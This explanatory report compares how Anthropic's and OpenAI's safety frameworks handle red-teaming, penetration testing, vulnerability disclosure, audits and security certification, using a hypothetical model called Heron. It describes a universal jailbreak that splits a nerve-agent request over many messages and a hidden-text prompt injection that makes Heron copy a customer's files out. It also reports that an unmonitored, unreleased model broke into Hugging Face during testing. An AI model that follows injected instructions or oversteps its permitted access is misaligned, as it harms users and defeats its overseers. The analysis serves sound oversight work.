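# Red-teaming, penetration testing and audits in frontier AI developers' safety frameworks: a comparison

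## What do red-teaming, penetration testing, vulnerability disclosure and audits each check?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them publish a safety framework, which is a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from those models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They rely mainly on four kinds of check to learn whether a model is dangerous and whether their precautions work. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail, as an adversary would. A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into defined computer systems. A vulnerability disclosure programme gives outsiders a published channel and rules for reporting flaws. An audit uses stated criteria to examine whether a company's claims are true or its controls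 work.

### Where safety frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. These policies were meant to name in advance the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, test for them, and tie stronger precautions to the results. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, still describes frameworks in roughly those terms, as setting out how and when a company will run its tests and how the results will affect decisions about developing or releasing a model. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks of this kind. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve such frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

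Legislators then began to build on these documents, and Stelling and colleagues describe two early cases. A developer can show that it complies with the European Union's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which obliges it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and a developer that breaks its own can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Legislators probably found the frameworks useful because frontier AI has few settled technical standards that a statute could cite, and the companies had already put procedures in writing. But a rule can be enforced with fines only if it is definite, and Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is not yet settled.

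### The object of each check

Red-teaming tests the model together with its safeguards, the measures that limit harm from it, such as training it to refuse, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and account monitoring. The tester usually has the same access as a user and works by typing prompts. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with its developers. That definition covers nearly any testing, and the term is disputed. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues for a definition that includes security as well as harmful outputs, since hackers can steal a model or extract data through a plug-in. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025)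 reports that the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria, and raises the concern that some red-teaming is done more for show than to reduce risk. A reader of a framework therefore learns very little from the word alone and needs to check what the testers attacked, with what access and for how long.

A penetration test checks whether attackers could break into the company's systems, including cloud accounts, staff laptops and the servers that hold the model weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run it without the developer's safeguards. NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* gives several definitions with two recurring features: testers mimic real attacks, often on live systems and with the tools that criminals use, and they work under set constraints. Most testers look for combinations of weaknesses that give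 more access than any single weakness would. Under some definitions, they also get source code and manuals that an outside attacker would lack. However, they have to stop when the contract ends, while a foreign intelligence service can keep trying. The test produces a list of ways into the systems, whereas a security certificate attests to a set of controls.

Vulnerability disclosure catches whatever flaws outsiders happen to find, rather than checking a fixed target. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, starts from the premise that a supplier's own teams may not discover every flaw. The agencies recommend a public policy that tells researchers where they may look, what they may not do and how to report.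 They also recommend safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith within the rules. A programme that pays for valid reports is called a bug bounty. Schaffer, Mell and colleagues (2023), writing for NIST, rank such reports among the best ways for developers to learn of security problems. This guidance was developed around ordinary software, where a vulnerability is a weakness in code, hardware or configuration. A jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, does not fit that definition well, and whether a company accepts reports of jailbreaks through its disclosure channel depends on its rules.

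An audit starts from a statement to be checked. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation. The audits they propose do both, and are carried out by third parties with access to non-public sources such as logs, decision records and staff. What an audit can show depends on its criteria. If the criterion is the company's own framework, a clean result shows that the company followed the framework, but not that the framework is adequate. Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no accepted set of sufficiently detailed audit criteria. They also warn of an "expectations gap" between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors undertake to examine.

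### One model and four flaws

Suppose a developer is about to release a model called Heron. It answers questions and writes code, and it reads documents for paying customers. The developer's framework requires safeguards against help with chemical weapons. According to the system card (the report a developer publishes with a model), a classifier screens every conversation.

A red-teamer with a chemistry degree finds that Heron refuses to discuss a nerve agent but answers when she writes the compound in an obscure notation and spreads the request over twenty mundane messages. The technique works for the whole class of such requests, which makes it a universal jailbreak. A penetration tester would not flag it, because the account was valid and the servers worked as intended. An auditor would find the system card accurate, because the classifier did screen the conversation, even though it failed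 to recognise the request. Outsiders might discover the technique after release, but they could include someone who wants to poison people.

The penetration testers find a forgotten server with an outdated login page. Behind that page they find a password that also opens the storage holding Heron's weights. Each weakness is minor on its own. The red-teamer, who works by typing prompts, can't see the server. An outside researcher might notice the login page, but CISA and its partners advise companies to permit only the exploitation needed to confirm a flaw, so she would report the page and stop before reaching the password. An auditor checking whether the company tests its systems every year, as it claims, would confirm that it does.

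Three weeks after release, the developer adds shared folders. A customer who knows something about security changes one digit in a web address and sees another firm's contracts. The red team and the penetration testers did their work before the feature existed, and the audit covered the preceding year, so it took someone using the product that week to find the flaw.

The remaining flaw is a false statement in the system card. To cut delays, engineers have routed one large customer's traffic around the classifier. The red team missed this because it worked through ordinary accounts, where the classifier runs. The penetration testers were looking for ways to break in, not reviewing settings that the company chose. Outsiders cannot see the routing. An auditor could find the discrepancy in an afternoon by comparing the live configuration with the published claim. Brundage and colleagues list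 that comparison, between the system that testers evaluated and the one that the company deployed, among an auditor's tasks.

A real flaw can fall under both red-teaming and penetration testing. Suppose a stranger sends a customer a document with hidden text that instructs Heron to copy the customer's files to an outside address, and Heron complies. Red teams look for this kind of misbehaviour by the model, and penetration testers look for ways that data can leave a system that should have held it, so each team can reasonably assume that the other has the flaw covered. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes that a red-team scenario becomes a penetration-test finding once testers show a feasible way for an attacker to influence the model and connect the resulting behaviour to a breach of what the system is there to do. By the same reasoning, a penetration test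 that covers only infrastructure is incomplete. The more freely a model acts on other systems, the more of its flaws will fall under both kinds of test.

### When a check happens

Cadence, the rule for when a check happens, takes three forms. A calendar rule sets an interval, such as twice a year. An auditor who comes every January could miss Heron's misrouted traffic for up to a year. Under a trigger rule, an event starts the check, such as a new model, a jump in capability or a serious incident. A continuous check runs all the time, usually as software that logs changes and raises alarms.

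Brundage and colleagues would set how often something is audited by how quickly it changes. Governance, safety culture and general security change slowly, so a deep assessment once or twice a year is enough. Training runs, releases and incidents call for a review when they occur. The live service's behaviour, its configuration and its users' habits can shift within days, and only automated monitoring can keep up. They would also have each audit conclusion state the conditions it depends on (the model version, the safeguard settings and how customers reach the model), and expire or be reviewed again if any of these changes materially.

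Each way of timing checks has a weakness. Outsiders can easily tell whether a company kept to a fixed schedule, but a company that tests every twelve months can release and retire a model between two tests. Testing in response to a trigger follows the risk more closely, but someone has to decide that the trigger has been met, and that person usually works for the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, there is no consensus yet on how large a change in capability should reopen an earlier conclusion. Continuous monitoring detects only what its designers thought to log. A disclosure channel is also open all year, but nobody is obliged to look for vulnerabilities to report.

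### Promises to test, to publish and to act

In its safety framework, a developer can promise to run a test, publish the findings, or act on them, and it can keep one of these promises without keeping the others. Suppose Heron's developer finds the chemistry jailbreak before release, says nothing and releases the model anyway. If it promised only to red-team, it has kept its word. If it had also promised to publish, it would have to tell readers of the system card that the safeguard fails, though probably only in outline, since a full description would show people how to use the jailbreak. Only a promise to act would oblige the developer to repair the safeguard or hold the model back.

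A promise to act needs a threshold and a consequence. Stelling and colleagues, who borrow from risk management in aviation and nuclear power, express this as an if-then pair: if a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a matching level, and if it cannot, the developer pauses. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found this part weak. For major steps such as pausing development, most companies wrote phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which are too vague for anyone to show that a company broke its promise. It was also unclear who had the final say. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores cover only the documents, which companies keep revising, and a company may act more firmly than its document requires.

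Ordinary software security handles this better. CISA and its partners ask suppliers to set time frames for repairing a reported flaw and for disclosing it, so the person who reported it can hold the supplier to both.

### Whose testers, and whose methods?

Internal testers know the system best and can start earliest, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues argue against relying on them alone because developers cannot foresee every external risk of what they build, and because safety teams face deadline pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. Even an internal audit department separate from the product teams does not meet the paper's standard for independence.

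However, the term "external" does not specify how much access or independence a tester has. An outside tester may have only a public account, or may be an assessor embedded in the company who works with its systems, records or staff. Developers generally grant privileged access by private contract, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what the tester may publish.

Outside testers also have different aims. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check whether the developer's own work was sound, from robustness assessments, which use other methods to test whether the conclusion holds. It adds a supplementary role, in which outside specialists help design or staff the developer's tests, mainly to extend the developer's work rather than check it.

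Suppose the developer reports that Heron scored just below the danger threshold on a test of biological weapons knowledge. The Forum describes three ways to confirm such a result, and each could turn up something different:

- An assessor who replicates the test might discover that the scoring program marked correct answers wrong when they came in an unexpected format. Replication may need a near-identical model and a full record of the original procedure, which are often hard to get.
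- A reviewer of the method might notice that the questions measure general microbiology and miss the steps that actually hold a weapon-maker back. This reviewer runs nothing, and so would overlook the scoring error.
- A holistic reviewer follows the argument from the score to the decision to release, and might object that the developer took an absence of evidence for evidence of safety. The documents in front of this reviewer describe the system as its designers intended it, which may differ from the system in operation.

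A robustness assessor would set aside the developer's test and see how well Heron does on different tasks. METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own aims, both work this way. Red-teaming of safeguards by outsiders, called adversarial testing, is also a robustness assessment. The results depend heavily on the tester's skill, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that the most dangerous attacks may be found only after release, when far more people are trying. A robustness assessor can show that the developer's test was too easy even when the other sort of assessor has correctly certified Heron's low score as the honest result of that test.

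How much outsiders should see is still disputed. The Forum, whose members are the companies under examination, would give assessors the minimum information necessary, while Brundage and colleagues want deep access under strict confidentiality. The Forum also suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, and that robustness testing becomes more useful as a model approaches one. But developers usually use their own tests to judge how close a model is. If those tests are too easy, the robustness assessment that might have revealed the problem may never take place.

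## When do developers' frameworks require red-teaming?

Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to red-team, but neither names a red-team result that would stop a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, came close by barring the company from widely releasing a model that might help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction until red-teaming had shown that the safeguards held. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July, keeps the red-teaming but drops that condition.

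OpenAI covers the subject in two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, sets out how the company decides whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards are good enough. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer document, it called the older one the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

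| | Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced in February 2026) | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Any generally accessible system | Safeguards on released models; Anthropic's own methods for auditing model behaviour | Dangerous capabilities; safeguards, as one possible test; company systems, for models at the "High" threshold | Dangerous capabilities; safeguards; security controls |
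| Testers | Not stated | Internal staff for one goal, otherwise not stated | Human experts; third parties if OpenAI thinks the case warrants it and good testers are available | Human experts; OpenAI "may" bring in outsiders |
| Trigger | A model reaches the weapons threshold, or Anthropic cannot rule that out | A standing activity for models at the weapons threshold; no event stated | OpenAI's safety group wants more evidence | OpenAI is judging whether a model has reached a new risk tier |
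| Recurrence | Not stated; safeguards need re-approval at least yearly | "Continually", with no interval | "Continuously" for safeguards, with no interval | Not stated |
| Red-team result that blocks release | Failure to show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get catastrophic help consistently | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Anthropic's old condition for release

Under version 2.2, Anthropic grouped its precautions into AI Safety Levels. It had to apply level 3 (ASL-3) once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or once the company could no longer rule this out. To meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, Anthropic then had to do seven things before release, including red-teaming, mapping the likely threats and showing that it could find and repair jailbreaks quickly.

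Anthropic's red-teaming had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. Nearly every qualifier leaves room for judgement. A system could still pass if a jailbreak worked only once, or if attackers obtained only information that a chemist could find as easily in a library. The requirement covered only generally accessible systems. For vetted customers, Anthropic could loosen the safeguards if other controls, such as logging and background checks, gave equivalent assurance.

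In a footnote, Anthropic declined to fix the number of hours, the level of access or the pass mark, because it thought a principled pass mark depends on factors such as how good its monitoring is and how fast it can respond to a jailbreak. This is a fair point, since a technique that works for an afternoon is less dangerous than one that works for a year. But without fixed criteria, nobody outside the company could tell when a model had failed. Anthropic also thought that a model might never pass if its developer released the weights or let untrusted users retrain it without supervision, because people could then probably remove the safeguards.

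If Anthropic could not show what the policy required, it promised to restrict deployment and further scaling. It could start with stopgaps that gave the same protection, such as blocking answers on a topic or using a weaker model for that topic. If no stopgap was adequate, it would withdraw the model, though it expected to do this rarely. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the evidence was sufficient.

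The imaginary model Heron would probably have failed, because the nerve-agent jailbreak against it worked for a whole class of requests and needed only an ordinary account. Its developer would have had to fix the classifier, find a stopgap or withhold the model.

### What version 3.4 keeps

Anthropic now promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models at the weapons threshold. These protections include red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence to assess the threat of jailbreaks continually. They also include classifiers at least as robust as the company's first generation, which it called Constitutional Classifiers. This requirement is the closest thing in the policy to a pass mark. If red-teamers found the new classifiers easier to beat than the originals, Anthropic would have broken its promise. But to establish this, someone would have to attack both generations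 with similar effort, and outsiders rarely have access to the old one.

Anthropic still includes a version of the old requirement in its recommendations for the whole industry. A developer whose model reaches the weapons threshold should make a strong case that jailbreakers cannot reliably and sustainably get around its safeguards. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

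The company attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence over safety research and policy. It also says that fixed lists of controls for future models proved too rigid. The argument about competitors has some force against a promise to stop training unilaterally, but much less against a promise to delay one product until a broken classifier works, because that delay would set a developer back far less than a pause in research.

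Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor. The second is when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Both commitments apply only to models Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning they could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. Heron's nerve-agent jailbreak would trigger neither commitment. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would decide.

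When Anthropic describes a precaution in a Risk Report, its periodic account of the risks of its deployed models, it must still either keep to that practice or track and report any noteworthy departure. It could therefore cut back its red-teaming without breaking the policy, as long as it reported the change. It would usually do so in the next Risk Report, so readers might not learn of the cut until months later.

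### Beating the bounty hunters

Version 3.4 also contains a goal for the quality of red-teaming, which is unusual. Anthropic wants its internal red team to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined.

An internal team would find it hard to match a bounty, which draws on many people with different habits and specialities, because the team has a limited staff who may come to think alike. If a company's own staff could match the bounty's participants, it would find more attacks before release, when it could still repair the safeguard privately.

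The goal is less binding than its wording suggests. Anthropic lists it among its plans for models that automate research, in a column that summarises commitments made elsewhere and adds none. It appears to come from the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety targets that Anthropic describes as public goals and "not hard commitments". The policy sets no deadline for the goal, but Anthropic promises to report on its status in Risk Reports and not to weaken Roadmap goals merely because it cannot reach them.

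The policy also doesn't explain how Anthropic will measure success. Anthropic could have its internal team and the bounty participants test the same safeguard for the same period and compare what they find. With less effort, it could check how many of the flaws reported through the bounty its own staff had already found. Either way, the company controls the benchmark. If it cut the rewards or invited fewer people, the bounty participants would find less and the internal team would look better without improving. A useful report on this goal would therefore state the number of bounty participants, the rewards and the time each side had. Even then, a team that finds more than bounty participants do might find less than a well-funded attacker who has no interest in collecting a bounty.

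### At OpenAI, red-teaming is one kind of evidence

Under the Preparedness Framework, expert red-teaming happens late in the process, if at all. OpenAI first decides whether the framework covers a planned release. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally. It also covers agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only staff use them, and major changes to an existing model, such as releasing its weights. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides unclear cases.

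Each in-scope model then goes through automated tests called scalable evaluations. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has reached that level, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive may include human red-teaming, expert consultations and laboratory studies.

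So if the automated scores stay low and the group sees no reason for doubt, OpenAI can release a model without expert red-teaming of its dangerous capabilities. Deep dives are meant partly to catch automated tests that understate a model's capabilities, but the low scores from such tests make a deep dive less likely. OpenAI mentions "periodic" deep dives to validate its automated tests, but doesn't say how often they happen.

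The Frontier Governance Framework is a little more definite. When OpenAI analyses whether a model has reached a threshold, it also considers further evidence "such as human expert red-teaming", though "such as" leaves it free to use something else. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, which reduces the harm an inconclusive test can do.

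### How OpenAI judges its safeguards

A model that reaches the High threshold, for instance by giving a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon, needs safeguards before release. OpenAI identifies the ways in which the harm could happen, chooses safeguards against each, and picks both a method for measuring how well each safeguard works and a level that it must reach. Its appendix suggests how red-teamers could supply the measurements:

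- They could try to get past the model's refusals, and record how much effort each success took. This gives a graded result that a simple pass or fail would hide.
- They could open accounts under false pretences to see how many they can create before the company notices.
- They could train a deliberately hostile AI agent, or pretend to be one, and check whether the monitoring system catches its harmful actions.
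- They could design situations that tempt the model itself to deceive or cause harm.

OpenAI presents these as illustrations and warns against treating them as a checklist. It must measure its safeguards, but it doesn't have to use red-teaming to do so. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, finds the structure more sensible than before but objects that the safeguard sections generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". This objection is mostly right. The framework requires OpenAI to set a level for each safeguard, but OpenAI does this case by case, and the framework doesn't state what the levels are.

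OpenAI also expects most releases to need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing, because it can reuse what it built for earlier models. Reuse saves effort when the models are similar, but it is riskier when the new model is more capable. For example, a classifier that worked well on the earlier model might miss requests written in a code that only the new one understands.

OpenAI decides whether to use outside testers. Under its voluntary Preparedness Framework, it will have third parties stress-test safeguards if it deems that a release warrants this and if high-quality testers are available. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy the law, OpenAI "may" seek such help, a slightly weaker commitment.

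Under the framework, OpenAI must not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards meet this standard, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, though the board can reverse the decision. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but it must say so publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk.

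The Safety Advisory Group could respond to Heron's jailbreak by recommending a repair, more tests or a narrower release. Neither document makes the red-teamer's finding decisive.

OpenAI's wording on red-teaming is firmest for its own computer systems. For models it classes as High, it requires adversarial testing of its corporate, research and product systems. This testing overlaps with penetration testing.

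### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August

These rules may soon change, as OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the level above High. During testing, another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building.

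OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by December 2026. The delay is awkward because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, declared that Astra had reached that level under the existing framework. The post has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, so OpenAI did specify some, but it seems to have done so in an announcement about one model before it had finished updating the framework.

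Version 2 of OpenAI's framework no longer fully describes what the company does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. It also mentions continuous red-teaming of the sandboxes that confine models during research. Version 2 contains neither the safety cases nor the three-stage sequence.

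### Which version, and for how long?

Red-teaming a model can mean testing what it is capable of or testing whether its safeguards work. Testing capabilities requires a version that rarely refuses, because refusals hide what the model can do. OpenAI tests such a version at its most powerful settings, with the best available software for letting it use tools. Under version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic also tested without the safety mechanisms, on the assumption that someone might jailbreak the model or steal its weights. To test the safeguards, testers have to attack the product with all the safeguards switched on.

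Capability testing and red-teaming of safeguards cannot replace each other. OpenAI once repeated its capability tests on the safeguarded model and took the lower scores as evidence of protection, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refuses plainly worded questions may still answer someone who spends a week rephrasing them.

Another problem is that the model may change between testing and release. OpenAI aims its capability tests at the "deployment candidate", the version it intends to release, and a significant change in how it offers the model can bring the release back under the framework. Smaller or compressed copies of a model that stayed below the High threshold ordinarily need no extra precautions, unless OpenAI has reason to think they have become markedly more capable.

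The frameworks contain almost no commitments about how much time testers get. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came closest. Under it, the company aimed to finish comprehensive capability tests, and make the decision based on them, within about a month of a jump in capability, but this deadline didn't guarantee red-teamers any minimum time. Version 3.4 and both OpenAI documents set no minimum either.

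Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic specifically promises to publish how many hours its red-teamers had or which version of the model they attacked. OpenAI promises to publish the "scope" of its testing for major releases, and Anthropic promises to include evaluations and their results in its Risk Reports, but a system card can omit both details without breaching either framework. Readers need these details to interpret a test that found no problems. OpenAI treats any single attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later achieve, and the less time testers had, the more that bound is likely to understate those abilities.

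### Should tests follow events or dates?

Red-teaming triggered by events tracks risk more closely than red-teaming on fixed dates, but a developer can more easily postpone it unnoticed. Anthropic's experience is relevant to both claims, although it concerns capability tests in general, not only red-teaming.

Anthropic's original policy set an interval of three months between rounds of tests. In its public changelog, Anthropic (2026) admits that it completed one round three days late. It argues that the extra time led to better tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The same review found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic does not blame the deadline for those omissions, but it did conclude that the three-month interval had led its teams to prioritise frequent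 tests over thorough ones and better methods.

A supporter of fixed dates could argue that they make delays easy to detect. Anyone with the records could see that Anthropic was three days late, and the company had to explain why. If the rule had been to test whenever a model became notably more capable, Anthropic could have argued that no test was due yet. But Anthropic was able to double the interval between tests, so a fixed schedule prevents a developer from deferring a test only if someone else sets the schedule.

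Event triggers depend on measuring capability, which is hard. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework required comprehensive tests after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which converts a model's improvement on relevant tasks into the increase in training compute that would have produced it. Anthropic called this measurement an open research question. It had no measure for improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and fine-tuning, so it required new tests after six months. The six-month rule matters more as developers get larger gains without much additional training. OpenAI attributes these gains to advances in reasoning.

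The Hugging Face breach shows how an event trigger can fail. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring is a different precaution from red-teaming, but any check required only after the developer judges a model dangerous will miss the models that the developer underestimates, which are the most likely to cause surprises.

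The stage reviews that OpenAI described in November partly solve this. A model needs a review before moving to the next stage, even if its developers believe it is harmless. But within a stage, staff could use a model internally for months and connect it to increasingly powerful tools without needing another review. A test due on a set date would cover such use.

Both companies describe red-teaming as continuous, or use a similar word, which sounds stronger than either approach, but neither specifies how much testing this involves. Two people attacking a classifier once a week could count, and no outsider could identify a test that the company had missed.

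The fixed schedules that remain in the current documents mostly apply to reporting. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and separately analyses any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already covered. Neither requires new red-teaming. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the formal reports it makes under European rules on its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

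Combining the two kinds of trigger would cover more than either does alone. Developers would red-team their safeguards again after a jump in capability or before a new stage of use, and at least every few months regardless. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had such a rule for capability tests, which were due after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months. For red-teaming of safeguards, it had only the yearly re-approval, which Anthropic could have granted based on the previous year's red-teaming.

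## What do the frameworks promise on penetration testing and security certification?

OpenAI and Anthropic both run penetration tests on their computer systems, but neither commits to a schedule for them in its framework. The firmest schedule comes from ISO 27001, a security certification that requires an audit every year, but these audits do not include attempts to steal anything.

After a jailbreak, a developer can repair a classifier or close an account, but it can't retrieve stolen weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore requires security controls for a model with High capability during development, while safeguards against misuse by customers can wait until external release. Security controls are the only precaution the framework lists as required for a model that reaches the High threshold for speeding up AI research.

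### How a penetration test runs

The company and the testers first agree on a scope, a list of the systems the testers may attack. The imaginary developer of Heron might include its website, its cloud accounts and the storage holding the weights, but leave out the firm that labels its training data. The two sides also decide whether to give the testers source code and network diagrams, which would let them examine more in the same time.

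The rules of engagement come next. They give the testers written permission, without which they would be committing a crime. They also set the hours of testing, forbid some techniques, such as crashing the live service, and specify whom to call if the testers come across customers' data or traces of a real intruder.

The testers then map the systems, look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. At Heron's developer, they would reach the weights through the forgotten server, and would normally stop once they had proved they could read the files.

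The penetration testers' report ranks each weakness by severity and explains how to reproduce it. The company chooses which weaknesses to fix, and the testers then run a retest, repeating the attacks that worked. A retest usually covers only the reported weaknesses, so it can miss a new one introduced by a fix. A promise to run penetration tests does not by itself commit the company to fixing weaknesses or having the fixes retested.

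### When the goal is to steal the weights

Unlike the red-teamers in the previous section, who attacked the model, a security red team attacks the company. It starts with a goal, such as copying Heron's weights unnoticed, and chooses its own route through people, buildings and networks. One member might call the help desk, pose as an engineer on holiday and ask for a new password, while another follows a courier into the office. Only a few managers know about the exercise, because it also tests whether the staff notice an intruder and how quickly they react. The drawback is that the team needs only one route that works, so it may never look at the others.

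Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists six stages or routes that an attack to steal data could involve. An intruder could get in through employees' devices, suppliers' software, the offices or cloud servers, then turn limited access into wider access, and finally move the data out. A penetration test of the company's web servers would cover part of one of these. Anthropic reports using red-team exercises to find gaps in its controls.

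Penetration testers can easily stop once they reach the storage and leave the last step, moving the data out, untested. Because weights are very large files, Anthropic has begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If Heron's weights filled one terabyte and the limit were ten megabits per second, copying them out would take just over nine days, which would give the defenders time to notice. A red team could test this defence by trying to send out a dummy file of the same size.

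### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 attest

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, judged against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company's management describes the system under review and lists its controls. The report must cover security, and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a given date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. For example, the auditor might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check that each lost access promptly. The report lists any failures, and a company can receive a favourable opinion despite some of them. Customers can usually read the report only after signing a confidentiality agreement.

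ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The certificate attests that a company has a working process for identifying risks to its information, choosing controls and reviewing the results. The company sets the scope of the certification and states which of the standard's 93 reference controls it applies and why it omits the rest. An independent certification body audits the process, checks it again at least once a year, and repeats the full audit every three years.

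Neither document specifies an attacker whom the company could keep out, and neither necessarily covers the model weights. A company could have its customer-facing product certified and leave out the research cluster where it trains the next model. Even within the scope, an auditor who samples from the company's list of servers will miss any that the company forgot to list. The certificates are still worth having, since intruders often exploit ordinary lapses such as accounts that nobody closed. But a reader who sees "ISO 27001 certified" should look for the scope statement before drawing any conclusion about model theft.

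### RAND's scale of attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker's operation that a system could probably withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
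| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND listed preliminary security measures for the levels but did not set up a scheme for certifying that developers meet them, so a developer that claims SL3 is relying on its own assessment.

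The resources in the table also help in judging a test. If two people spend two weeks attacking a company and fail, that is some evidence that the company meets SL2, but very little that it meets SL3. An attack by ten professionals over several months would be a fair test of SL3. Hardly any company could arrange a fair test of SL4, because state agencies can intercept communications and recruit employees in ways that hired testers legally cannot.

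### OpenAI lists its checks without dates

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says that internal and external assessments validate its security controls. It lists red-teaming, penetration testing, vulnerability scanning (automated searches for known flaws), SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification. The mix is sensible because red teams and auditors miss different problems. But the framework doesn't specify how often any of the five takes place, what it covers, or which attackers the controls should stop.

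OpenAI describes its security programme as "aligned with" ISO 27001 and three related standards on cloud security and privacy. A company can declare itself aligned without the outside assessment that certification requires. OpenAI mentions certification only for ISO 27001 in its list of checks.

OpenAI does set one deadline, which is to assess the framework itself at least every twelve months. The purpose is to check whether the document is still adequate, so OpenAI could complete the assessment on time without any penetration testing of its systems that year.

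The Preparedness Framework also requires regular independent security audits, with public summaries of the findings, but OpenAI doesn't define "regular". Outsiders may be able to notice a lapse only in the annual visits under ISO 27001, because a company that misses them eventually loses its certificate.

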